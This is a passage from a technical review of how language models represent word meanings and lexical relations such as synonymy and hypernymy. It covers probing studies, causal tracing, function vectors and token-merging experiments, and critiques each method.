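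On another set of pairs, rated for general relatedness, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.755 and 0.753. The language model's advantage is therefore specific to similarity, as one would expect if its vectors represent kinds of things as well as the contexts in which words appear.

However, the comparison somewhat favors LLaMA3-70B, which gets a description of the concept, while FastText gets only the word. The description identifies the intended sense and often names the category. Xu and colleagues partly address this by including DeConf, a set of vectors that use WordNet to separate the senses of a word. DeConf scored 0.513, so information about word senses isn't enough to close the gap.

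In the second comparison, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. LLaMA3-70B's choice was the object outside the pair with the most similar vectors. It matched the human choice 52.41% of the time, compared with 43.49% for FastText, 49.71% for DeConf and 33.3% for random guessing. The researchers estimated from disagreement among people that no method could exceed 67.67%. LLaMA3-70B therefore covers a little over half of the distance between chance and this ceiling, and its lead over DeConf is small.

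Xu and colleagues identified the property that mattered most to each human choice and counted how often the model failed for each property. The seven properties with the highest failure rates were all colours: yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white. Texture came next, followed by shape. If people group a lemon with a yellow raincoat rather than a fire engine because of their colour, a text-based model is likely to group the objects by what they are for instead.

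The article suggests that such properties are hard to learn from text, or missing from it, and notes that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. The descriptions may also be part of the problem, since a definition of a raincoat would not normally mention that the one in the picture is yellow.

The researchers could also use the vectors to predict part of the activity in brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. In the early visual areas, which process simpler features, vectors built from human similarity judgments explained more of the activity.

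All of this evidence is correlational, because Xu and colleagues never alter a hidden state to see whether the answer changes. They also acknowledge that models work token by token and don't necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text. Two dozen demonstrations followed by a definition is an unusual prompt, and it may bring out a structure that plays little part elsewhere.

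### Which layers hold the word

A vector from the end of the network can't show where the model works out the word. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, looked for the place with causal tracing. They used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, after fine-tuning it on WordNet definitions. The method has three steps:

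1. Run the model on a definition that it answers correctly and record all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the words in the definition, which disrupts the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation and measure how much this helps the model recover the correct answer.

Repeating the last step for every position and layer produces a map of the activations that matter most. The researchers made separate maps for hidden states, attention and the feedforward networks.

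The most influential hidden states were nearly always in the last few layers and at the words after the definition, "is often referred to as:". Layers 21 and above accounted for over 85% of the top ten. This result largely follows from the method. The last layer's state at the final position completely determines the next token, so restoring it always restores the answer. States near that layer and position would have high values for any task.

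In the other two maps, attention had the strongest influence around layers 16 to 18, again at the last token, while the feedforward networks had two clusters of influence. One was around layers 17 to 19, and the other was in the first few layers, where the important positions were often informative words in the definition. For "the boundary of a surface", which defines "edge", the strongest effect within the definition was at "boundary". A plausible interpretation is that early layers process the informative words at their own positions, and that attention then gathers the results at the end of the prompt.

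The layer numbers are approximate because the researchers restored attention and feedforward networks ten layers at a time, more than a third of the model. Noise can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Similar patterns in a Spanish version of the model support the result. So do similar patterns for definitions that ChatGPT reworded, though this check covers only the 42% of them that the model still got right.

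In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) examined every layer of Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, three small open models. He points out that the 2024 preprint by Xu and colleagues neither compares layers nor alters activations. His test set has 200 concrete nouns with new descriptions, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the text before, although language models wrote the descriptions.

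He first compared the model's state at the word "called", which ends the description, with its state after reading the name. The score depends on whether the correct name's state is closer to the description's state than those of ten control names of similar familiarity and length. He then copied states from the description into a prompt that reads only "this object" and checked whether the correct name became more probable. For comparison, he copied in random vectors of the same length and states from descriptions of other objects, including closely related ones. States copied from a description of an owl should make "owl" more likely than states copied from a description of a hawk.

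The description's states contained information about the name for all three models and every type of description, by the criteria he had fixed in advance. The evidence came from layers between 40% and 75% of the network's depth. He excluded later layers, a stricter choice than that of Xu and colleagues, whose vectors come from very near the end of the network.

The strength of the effect depended on which states he copied. Copying the states of all the tokens in the description worked well, but copying only the state at "called" from halfway through the network had a weak effect. He also inserted the state into another prompt to see whether the model would produce the name, but accuracy stayed near chance.

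Halfway through their layers, these models don't seem to have assembled the name at the last position. Most of the information needed to produce it is still spread over the description. Copying all of that information is close to copying the description itself, as Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges, because the remaining layers can use it to compute the name as they normally would. The strongest result therefore doesn't prove that the name was already there.

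*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) reports a related difference between positions. Using models that handle both text and images, it takes a hidden state from a question that describes an object without naming it, and inserts that state into a request for a picture. If the picture shows the object, the state contained enough information to draw it. In one of the models, Show-o2, states from the last word of the description produced the right object for 10 to 12 of 15 questions at each of the late layers listed. States from just before the answer did so for 11 questions at one layer, but for at most 3 at each of the others.

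The sample is small, and a failed picture may only mean that the image generator couldn't use that state. Even so, the result shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of layer. A researcher who read only the position before the answer, at the wrong layer, would have concluded that the object wasn't represented.

*Before the Word* also examines cases where a model can't produce a name from a description but can pick out the right description when given the name. The model's hidden states might be as good in these cases as when naming succeeds, with the failure coming later, or they might already be worse. To test this, Cárdenas Piepereit measured how similar the hidden states were for a description and its paraphrase. In Phi-3-mini, they were about as similar when naming failed as when it succeeded. In SmolLM2, they were less similar when naming failed, but this difference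 didn't hold up under other reasonable analyses. The results for Qwen2-0.5B were inconclusive. He suggests that the smaller models may lack the capacity to represent rarely named objects well, but he didn't test this.

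## Finding synonyms and hypernyms in hidden states

The synonym and hypernym tasks rely more on the model's own knowledge than the inverse dictionary task does, because the prompt gives only a word and a relation instead of a description of the answer. To find that knowledge, researchers either train a probe to identify the relation between two given words from their hidden states, or study a model that is given one word and must produce the other.

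Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, so a method that labels "happy" and "joyful" as synonyms should give the same label when their order is reversed. For hypernymy, reversing the order must change the label, because "animal" is a hypernym of "dog" but "dog" is a hyponym (a more specific term) of "animal".

### What cosine similarity misses

Suppose that a model represents "dog" as (3, 4) and "animal" as (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is

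(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

in either order. The vectors do contain a difference that could indicate direction, since "animal" minus "dog" is (1, −1) and "dog" minus "animal" is (−1, 1). Cosine similarity discards it.

Antonyms cause another problem. Imagine describing each word by how often it fills the gap in "I feel ...", "a ... person" and "a ... occasion":

| Word | "I feel ..." | "a ... person" | "a ... occasion" |
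|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| sad | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| joyful | 2 | 1 | 5 |

With these invented counts, the cosine between "happy" and "sad" is 0.99, but only 0.72 between "happy" and "joyful". Language models learn from much richer information than three counts, but they also learn which words fit which contexts, and antonyms often fit the same ones.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, measured cosine similarity within and between groups of synonym pairs, antonym pairs and random pairs. They used Pythia-70M (a small 2023 model built for interpretability research), the smallest GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the input embeddings, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all representations became similar to one another, though a slight separation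 returned in Llama's final layer.

Even so, the models may still encode the distinction. If all the vectors share a large common component, their cosines will be close to 1 whatever else they contain. For example, adding 20 to every number in the table raises both cosines above 0.99 but leaves the differences between the words unchanged. The usual correction is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its average across words and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) gained 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points from standardising when they used cosines to compare a word's meaning in two sentences. Diera and Scherp describe standardising the inputs to their trained probes, but not the vectors in their cosine comparison.

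### Training a probe on word pairs

A trained probe can weight the dimensions that distinguish relations and ignore the rest. Diera and Scherp built theirs as follows:

1. They drew 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "table".
2. They put 80% of the pairs in a training set and 20% in a test set, with no lemma in both. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "dogs" could not appear in the test set if "dog" was in the training set.
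3. They inserted each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and ran the model on them.
4. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the sentence, which gave a single vector x.
5. They fitted a linear classifier that computes a score for each of the five classes, score(c) = w(c) · x + b(c), and picks the class with the highest score. The weights w(c) and the constant b(c) come from the training pairs.

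Random guessing would get 20% of the test pairs right. The table gives each class's accuracy in percent at its best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

| Class | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 49 (46) | 54 (50) | 74 (72) |
| Antonyms | 68 (65) | 73 (68) | 98 (91) |
| Hypernyms | 54 (50) | 56 (52) | 75 (66) |
| Hyponyms | 58 (55) | 64 (59) | 84 (80) |
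| Unrelated | 55 (49) | 68 (62) | 93 (86) |

Antonyms are the easiest relation for the probe in every model, although cosine similarity barely separated them from synonyms. Diera and Scherp rank synonyms as the hardest, but hypernyms have a lower average in Llama.

The high antonym scores may partly reflect features of WordNet other than meaning. Many of its antonym pairs differ only by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy", and a probe could recognize such pairs even if it hadn't seen any of the words in training. WordNet also has no hypernyms for adjectives, so a probe that detects two adjectives can rule out two of the five classes. But adjectives make up only 11% of the data, so this can't explain most of the result.

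### Reversing the pair

Averaging the hidden states makes the direction of a relation harder to detect. "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" contain the same tokens, so their averages are identical before the first layer. Only the layers' processing can make them differ. In these models, a word's hidden state can depend on the words before it but not on those after it, so word order can affect the hidden states.

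Diera and Scherp tested direction by swapping the words in each hypernym and hyponym pair and swapping the correct label too. These are the accuracies, again in percent:

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym pairs, original order | 69 | 71 | 88 |
| Hypernym pairs, reversed | 60 | 63 | 81 |
| Hyponym pairs, original order | 67 | 74 | 89 |
| Hyponym pairs, reversed | 43 | 45 | 65 |

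A probe that ignored order would give both versions of a pair the same label, so it could never get both right. The Llama probe labelled 89% of hyponym pairs correctly in one order and 65% in the other, so it must have labelled at least 54% correctly in both. The same calculation gives minimums of 69% for Llama's hypernym pairs, but only 19% for GPT-2's hyponym pairs and 10% for Pythia's. The Llama probe clearly uses order, although these minimums assume that both scores come from the same layer, which isn't certain because the best layer often differed between the two orders.

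Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. The test doesn't quite support this, because reversing a hyponym pair makes it a hypernym pair. The low scores in the last row therefore show the probe failing to recognise hypernymy in pairs it handled well before they were reversed. This may be partly because the hypernym and hyponym sets contain different pairs. The paper is also inconsistent about order, giving "dog → animal" in its list of examples for hypernymy but "The word animal relates to dog" in its description of the reversal test. It is safer to conclude only that the probe captures direction imperfectly.

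### Adding and removing sparse features

Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders to find out which parts of a hidden state the probe relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary, which here had 32,768 entries. Researchers hope that a feature will correspond to something recognisable more often than a single number in the hidden state does.

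Diera and Scherp trained a linear probe on the features, then selected the 256 to 296 features with the largest weights for each relation, less than 1% of the dictionary. They added these features to the states of unrelated pairs and counted how often the probe's answer switched to the relation. They also removed the features from pairs that did have the relation and counted how often the probe stopped detecting it. In Llama, the results were:

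| Relation | Switched to the relation after adding | Lost the relation after removing |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 66% | 24% |
| Antonyms | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernyms | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponyms | 75% | 41% |

In the smaller models, the changes were weak or unstable. For GPT-2, adding features changed the answer at most 9% of the time. Diera and Scherp interpret the hypernym figures as a sign of redundancy, because adding a few features is enough to produce the signal, but removing them often leaves enough others to sustain it.

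These results describe the probe more than the model. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so changing the features with the largest weights is bound to change the score a lot. As a control, Diera and Scherp changed randomly chosen features, which had less than a tenth of the effect. But random features mostly have smaller weights, so a smaller effect is expected. Diera and Scherp didn't check whether the changes affected the words Llama produced, and they limit their causal claims to the probe.

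Diera and Scherp also tested the Llama probes on wordings that didn't appear in training. The average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47% for "A occurs with B" and to 55% for the bare pair "A B", though the best layers still reached 92% and 74%. They take this as evidence that the relation is still represented when the wording changes, but that the probe becomes badly calibrated. They may be right, but picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the test results biases the comparison towards this conclusion.

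### Familiar words and lexical memorisation

The unrelated pairs in this experiment, such as "dog" and "table", are easy to reject because the words have little to do with each other. A probe could therefore find hypernyms by checking only that two words share a topic and that one is more general. It would then also accept "dog" and "bird", since both words concern animals and "bird" is more general, even though a dog is not a bird.

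Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) included such near misses in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Their data came from 576 nouns that have a single sense in WordNet and belong to nine categories: birds, insects, fish, vehicles, tools, buildings, trees, flowers and vegetables. Half the test pairs matched a noun with its correct category, such as "skyscraper" and "building". The rest paired a noun with a wrong category of the same broad kind, such as "skyscraper" and "vehicle".

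Each word appeared in its own sentence from Wikipedia. If u and v are BERT's vectors for the two words, the probe received

x = [u, v, v − u, u ⊙ v]

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. The third part changes sign when the words swap places, so the probe has access to direction. A small network with one hidden layer then decided whether the second word was a hypernym of the first.

The probe got 92.81% right when the nouns were new but their categories had appeared in training. When the categories were new too, it got 58.48%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some later accounts of this experiment mistakenly describe the easier condition as having familiar nouns and new categories.

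Researchers call this kind of problem lexical memorisation. In the simplest case, a probe learns that certain words are usually correct answers. If "animal" is the right hypernym in most training pairs that contain it, the probe can accept "animal" every time and ignore the other word. Ravichander and colleagues tested for this by giving a probe only the hypernym. Its accuracy was 48.36% with familiar categories, so the 92.81% accuracy must depend on both words.

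The probe more likely learned a separate test for each category. For example, it could learn that when the second word is "bird", the first word's vector should resemble the vectors for "robin" and "pigeon". This test works for a new bird but fails for a category that wasn't in training, so the result doesn't show that the probe found a general relation between a specific term and a broader one. The result is still good evidence that BERT's vector for "robin" identifies it as a bird, because the fixed word vectors of fastText, word2vec and GloVe reached at most 62.46% on the same pairs.

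The low score for new categories doesn't prove that BERT lacks such a relation. With only nine categories and three rounds of cross-validation, the probe probably learned from about six categories in each round and was tested on the other three. Six may be too few to learn what hypernyms have in common, even if the vectors contain that information. False acceptances made up 79.4% of the errors.

### Relations across separate sentences

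A probe can also predict a word's place in the WordNet hierarchy instead of choosing between labels. Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček did this with BERT in 2021. Their structural probe rotates the hidden states and rescales the resulting dimensions, many of them to zero. If B stands for both steps, the probe fits

distance(i, j) ≈ ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖² and depth(i) ≈ ‖B h(i)‖²

where distance is the number of steps between two words in WordNet, depth is the number of steps from the top, and each quantity has its own rescaling.

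In a simple tree, one word is above another exactly when the distance between them equals their difference in depth, so accurate predictions of both would identify hypernyms. Distance is symmetric, so depth is needed to tell which word is the hypernym. For example, "animal" is seven steps above "dog", so their distance and their difference in depth are both seven. "Dog" and "cat" are four steps apart, through "carnivore", but they have the same depth, so neither is a hypernym of the other.

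Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that Limisiewicz and Mareček could predict both quantities accurately from about 20 dimensions of BERT's space. Cao and colleagues add that this holds only for words in the same sentence, where each word's vector can absorb information from the other.

Their own experiment keeps the words apart. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word, and they excluded pairs from the same sentence. They added two relations to the usual four. A meronym is a part, as "leg" is of "body", and a holonym is the whole. They combined the two vectors with a bilinear probe, which learns a matrix W for each relation r and computes

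score(r) = uᵀ W(r) v

The matrix lets the probe's score depend on the order of the two words. If "dog" is u = (3, 4), "animal" is v = (4, 3), and the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the score is 3 × 3 − 4 × 4 = −7. Swapping the words gives 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7. A symmetric matrix would give the same score in both orders, as a synonym probe should.

Cao and colleagues kept the lemmas in the training and test sets separate. They also removed one of the two orders of every pair, so the probe couldn't learn from examples that reversing a hypernym pair makes a hyponym pair. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so a corrected score of 0 means that the model's vectors were no more useful than random ones. The table shows corrected scores for Llama 3.1 8B and fastText. "Identified" is an F1 score, and "Both orders" is the share of pairs that the probe labelled correctly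 in both orders.

| Relation | Identified, Llama | Identified, fastText | Both orders, Llama | Both orders, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Hyponym | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Holonym | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Meronym | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Llama's vectors are better than fastText's for the directional relations, but no better for synonyms or antonyms. Llama mostly scored higher than ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, and LLaDA, which generates text by gradually filling in gaps.

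The synonym result is surprising because a model that learns words from their contexts should represent synonyms similarly. One reason is that Cao and colleagues excluded pairs such as "bird" and "birds", which a probe could match by their shared stem. They also describe a 2021 study by Marcos Garcia that found a similar weakness in BERT. Garcia put "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" into the same sentence about going to the airport. The vector for "coach" should be closer to the one for "bus" than to the one for "bicycle", but the synonyms were closer in fewer than half of his cases, possibly because the shared sentence made all the vectors similar.

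The antonym scores deserve less weight because the probe had few distinct examples. The dataset's 95,066 pairs of antonym tokens are repeated uses of only 137 pairs of senses.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the probe captures the transitivity of hypernymy by training it only on direct pairs, such as "gym" and "building", and testing it on pairs two to nine steps apart, such as "gym" and "object". For Llama, the corrected score was above 0.10 at two to six steps and fell below zero at nine. The probe seems to generalize a little beyond direct pairs, then fail as the words become less alike.

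They also tested whether the probe depends on the word or on its context. They removed the word from Llama's representation by using the hidden state at the position before it, and removed the context by disrupting the attention weights. Llama's hypernym score fell on average by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the correct context, while ModernBERT's fell by 0.11 and 0.15. Llama's hidden states therefore seem to encode the hypernym relation mostly through the word's identity, while ModernBERT depends somewhat more on context.

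These scores are much lower than the accuracies of up to 98% that Diera and Scherp report for the same Llama model, partly because the scales differ and Cao and colleagues' data contain far more unrelated pairs than antonyms. A more fundamental difference is that Diera and Scherp put both words in one prompt, so Llama's layers could compare them, and the probe may be detecting the result of that comparison. Cao and colleagues' probe has to compare vectors that the model computed in separate sentences. Llama could identify two words as antonyms whenever they appear together without storing that relation in the vector for each word. Cao and colleagues' main results also come from the last layer, which may be a poor place to look for the meaning of the current word.

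### Which layers hold a word's meaning

Liu and colleagues studied this question in Llama 2, an open model from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They used the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". The researchers compared the word's hidden states in the two sentences at a given layer and answered "same" if their cosine similarity was above a threshold. They set the threshold on 638 examples and tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing would get 50% right, and people get about 80%.

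This simple method is limited in Llama 2, which processes text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state at "bank" depends only on "the bank", so it can't show which meaning is intended. Liu and colleagues therefore also repeated each sentence and used the word's hidden state in the second copy, which can draw on the whole sentence from the first. In a third setup, they asked the model for the word's meaning "in one word" and used the hidden state at the prompt's final colon, just before the answer.

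| Model and setup | Best accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original sentence | 63.6% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2, sentence repeated | 68.1% | 8 of 32 |
| Llama 2, prompt for one word | 72.7% | 21 of 32 |
| BERT-large | 71.0% | 22 of 24 |

In Llama 2, the hidden state at the word itself was most informative in the lower layers and became less so further up, whereas in BERT-large it was most informative near the top. This difference fits the models' training objectives. BERT is trained to fill in the word at the current position, which favors preserving that word's meaning through all its layers. Llama 2 is trained to predict the next word, so its upper layers can replace information about the current one.

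Results at two other positions support this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with depth at the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence, where the model should be predicting that word. Accuracy also kept rising at the colon in the one-word prompt. Information about a word's meaning can therefore be strongest in the lower layers at the position where the model processes the word, and in the upper layers at the position where it is about to output the word.

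Diera and Scherp's results offer a later comparison, on Llama 3.1 and for relations rather than word senses. They report that the signal for relations is concentrated in the middle layers, but their main measure can't establish this. They calculated a centre of mass,

centre = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

where a(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l. After they rescaled the layers to run from 0 to 1, the centre was close to 0.5 for every relation and model. But if accuracy were the same at every layer, the centre would be exactly 0.5. Their accuracies are indeed nearly flat, with the best layer usually only 2 to 7 points above the average, and the location of the peak was very uncertain. The data fit a relation that a probe can read at almost any depth at least as well as one that emerges in the middle.

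The two findings are compatible. Diera and Scherp averaged over all tokens, which mixes positions where the model reads a word with positions where it predicts one and could hide opposite trends. A layer profile therefore describes a particular position and task and may not apply to word meaning in general.

### Recognising a relation and producing a word

In the WordNet experiments described earlier, Llama3-8B produced the listed synonym for 10.80% of the items and the listed hypernym for 15.30%. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled 74% of synonym pairs and 75% of hypernym pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable because the probe is given both words and picks one of five labels, while the model is given one word and must produce the single accepted answer from its whole vocabulary.

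Which relation is harder can differ between the two tasks. Diera and Scherp cite a 2024 study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues in which language models predicted hypernyms better than hyponyms. Their own probe does better on hyponyms, with 84% against 75% for hypernyms in Llama. A possible explanation is that "dog" has a few standard hypernyms but hundreds of hyponyms. Having so many options makes it hard to produce the expected hyponym, but doesn't matter when "beagle" is already in the prompt.

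BERT's ability to produce hypernyms also depends on how the prompt is worded. Besides using their probe, Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and had it predict the missing word. In an earlier test by Allyson Ettinger with 18 nouns, BERT's top five predictions always included the right category. With the 576 nouns, they included it only 48.96% of the time. When Ravichander and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the nine categories, so that other valid answers would not count as errors, BERT chose the right category for 67.53% of the nouns.

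Accuracy fell to 44.1% when the sentences were plural, as in "Robins are ...". BERT completed "A car is a ..." with "vehicle" but "Cars are ..." with "trees". It was right in both forms for only 36.63% of the nouns. Choosing the category with the nearest word2vec vector was slightly less accurate than BERT in the singular, at 60.59%, but was right in both forms more often, for 43.75% of the nouns.

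Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's success with singular nouns isn't systematic knowledge, because a person who knows that a car is a vehicle also knows that cars are vehicles. They found that BERT was right 78.34% of the time, well above its average, for pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact pattern "[noun] is a [category]", so its success may come partly from memorized training sentences.

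The plural test also has a weakness, because "Cars are" usually precedes an adjective or a verb. All nine categories may have been unlikely continuations, and small differences between them could decide the answer. A failure on the plural form shows that the answer depends on the wording, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of cars as vehicles. After all, the probe could identify familiar categories from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

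Other researchers have obtained better or worse results with different prompts and accepted answers. Hanna and Mareček report in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* that BERT reached up to 57% accuracy on a set of words whose hypernyms it could in principle guess. Mircea and Cheung (2023) built a larger set of 5,217 hypernym prompts in *BALAUR* that allows several correct answers.

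In their main experiment, Mircea and Cheung trained a BERT-type model with an added objective that makes the hidden state of "fox", for example, easy to match with the concepts "canine" and "animal" through a learned transformation. The model generally did better on tasks that require hypernyms and slightly better at filling in ordinary missing words. This suggests that relations in the hidden states can influence what a model produces. But the extra training used WordNet and changed the whole model, so the improvement may not have come only through the hidden states.

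Examples in the prompt can also help. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B lists of 32 word pairs, then tested it on a word from the list. The rule for pairing was to match each word with a synonym, an antonym or a random token. In the hardest version, which used the labels of a text classification dataset with many categories, the model scored 95.8% for synonyms, 84.5% for antonyms and 59.8% for random tokens.

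The correct pair was always in the prompt, so the model could have copied the answer. It did much better with synonyms, which means it was using a relation it had already learned. Li and colleagues then chained synonyms together, which quickly leads to pairs that look arbitrary, such as "adamant" and "company", which are linked through two senses of "firm". Scores fell as the chains grew longer. The researchers consider this a sign that the model builds unfamiliar rules from familiar ones, but longer chains also produce less natural pairs, which alone might make them harder.

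### Relations as instructions inside the model

If a few examples can make a model produce antonyms, something in its hidden states must record that antonyms are required. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated this information. They ran models on prompts with several solved examples, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", and looked for the attention heads whose outputs had the largest causal effect on the answer. A small number of heads turned out to carry most of the information about the task. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector,

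v = Σ ā(head), over the selected heads

where ā(head) is a head's average output at the last token across many prompts for the same task. The researchers then added v to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples:

h′ = h + v

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example in which adding the antonym vector makes the model answer "bad" to the prompt "good:". The same method would give a synonym vector if the examples were pairs such as "happy: joyful".

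The vector must work like an instruction, which the remaining layers combine with the word in the prompt to find the answer. It can't simply be the difference between a word and its antonym. If adding it to the representation of "good" produced that of "bad", and adding it to that of "bad" produced that of "good", then adding it twice would change nothing, which is possible only if the vector is zero.

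Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had strong effects in the middle layers, including in ordinary text that didn't resemble the original lists. They also tested whether the vectors only make a certain kind of output, such as adjectives, more likely. The vectors often contained such information, but it wasn't enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. To some extent, they could also add two function vectors to make the model perform a combination of tasks.

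A related method extracts the instruction directly from the residual stream after a set of examples, without selecting heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the extracted vectors, which are called task vectors. Both methods are based on the assumption that the model first infers the task and then applies it to the new word.

This is stronger evidence than a trained probe, because adding the vector changes the word the model produces. But the experiments cover mostly older or small models. *Attention Mean Fields* repeated the antonym test on GPT-J-6B, from 2021, and Gemma-2-2B, from 2024. Function vectors also contain little information about the words themselves. The vector for antonyms is the same whether the prompt contains "good" or "hot", so the knowledge that "bad" goes with "good" must come from elsewhere in the model.

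## Merging tokens inside the model to find where meaning is combined

A tokeniser may split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". None of these pieces relates to mammals on its own, so to represent the word's meaning, a model must combine them somewhere between its first and last layers. It must also combine the words in a phrase, since "a domesticated animal that barks" describes a dog only as a whole. Aljaafari and colleagues designed Constituent-Aware Pooling (CAP) to find out where this happens. At a chosen layer, CAP replaces the hidden states of the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, which the remaining layers then process.

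### How the merging works

If a model already represents a word as a unit at some layer, later layers should need only one vector for it, so merging the word's tokens at that layer should not change the answer. If the answer changes, Aljaafari and colleagues infer that the model has not yet formed a stable representation of the word.

Word-level CAP uses the tokeniser to determine which tokens belong to the same word. Phrase-level CAP uses a parser called Benepar to divide the prompt into its grammatical parts. The researchers tested Benepar on 1,000 expert-annotated sentences from film reviews, and it had an F1 score of 0.956 for the largest parts, those directly below the whole sentence. It may do worse on definitions, because a prompt such as "lacking embellishment or ornamentation is called a" is less like ordinary English.

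Suppose that a unit runs from position s to position e, and X[t] is the hidden state at position t. CAP has four ways of computing the merged vector:

- sum: X[s] + ... + X[e]
- mean: the sum divided by the number of tokens, e − s + 1
- maximum: the largest value in each dimension
- last token: X[e]

For example, let the hidden states have only two numbers, with "m" at (1, 4), "amm" at (2, −2) and "al" at (6, 1). Then the merged vectors are

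sum = (9, 3), mean = (3, 1), maximum = (6, 4), last token = (6, 1)

The sum and the mean point in the same direction and differ only in length. The maximum takes its 6 from "al" and its 4 from "m", so it can point in a direction that none of the pieces had. The last-token rule discards "m" and "amm".

Merging also shortens the sequence. If K is the original number of positions, the new number is

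G = K − Σ (e − s), over all merged units

so "mammal is a type of" shrinks from seven positions to five, a reduction of 29%.

Each experiment measures the drop in accuracy, ΔA = A(before) − A(after), in percentage points. The test contains only items that the model got right before merging, so the drop is the share of those items that it gets wrong afterward.

A small drop in performance shows that the later layers don't need the separate states. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the model may still need the pieces separately or may have combined them in a form that averaging destroys. As with any altered hidden state, the result may also be too different from the later layers' usual inputs for them to process correctly.

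### Merging words in definitions

The table shows the word-level drops on the inverse dictionary task, before fine-tuning, for four of the eight open-weight models that Aljaafari and colleagues tested. The models date from 2019 to 2024. Depth is the layer's position in the network, so 25% is about layer 8 of the 32 in Llama3-8B.

| Model | Depth | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
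| GPT-2 large | 1% | 6.70 | 9.15 | 8.06 | 23.10 |
| | 25% | 5.63 | 4.94 | 5.19 | 19.43 |
| | 75% | 2.39 | 2.62 | 5.28 | 6.31 |
| | 100% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 23.75 | 23.51 | 97.91 | 98.46 |
| | 25% | 19.27 | 16.20 | 86.32 | 88.50 |
| | 75% | 24.74 | 31.03 | 52.38 | 62.65 |
| | 100% | 10.61 | 10.61 | 6.87 | 8.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 11.44 | 12.27 | 12.63 | 14.94 |
| | 25% | 9.11 | 8.59 | 18.61 | 17.89 |
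| | 75% | 3.79 | 4.00 | 7.23 | 5.30 |
| | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Llama3-8B | 1% | 24.94 | 24.99 | 25.49 | 99.97 |
| | 25% | 5.74 | 5.87 | 20.02 | 94.57 |
| | 75% | 3.54 | 3.40 | 7.31 | 60.40 |
| | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 8.41 |

When tokens are merged by sum or mean, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3-8B keep over 90% of their answers from 25% depth onwards. Gemma-2B is less stable, and mean pooling hurts it more at 75% depth than at 25%.

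The low figures partly reflect how few words the tokenisers split. In GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5-3B, merging removes only 3% of the positions in an average definition prompt. A single merge removes 6.7% of the positions in a 15-token prompt, so an average of 3% suggests that more than half of the prompts contain no split word. CAP changes nothing in those prompts, so their answers can't become wrong. If 45% of prompts contain a split word, GPT-2 large's drop of 4.94 points at 25% depth corresponds to about 11 points among the prompts that CAP changed. The paper doesn't report results for these prompts separately.

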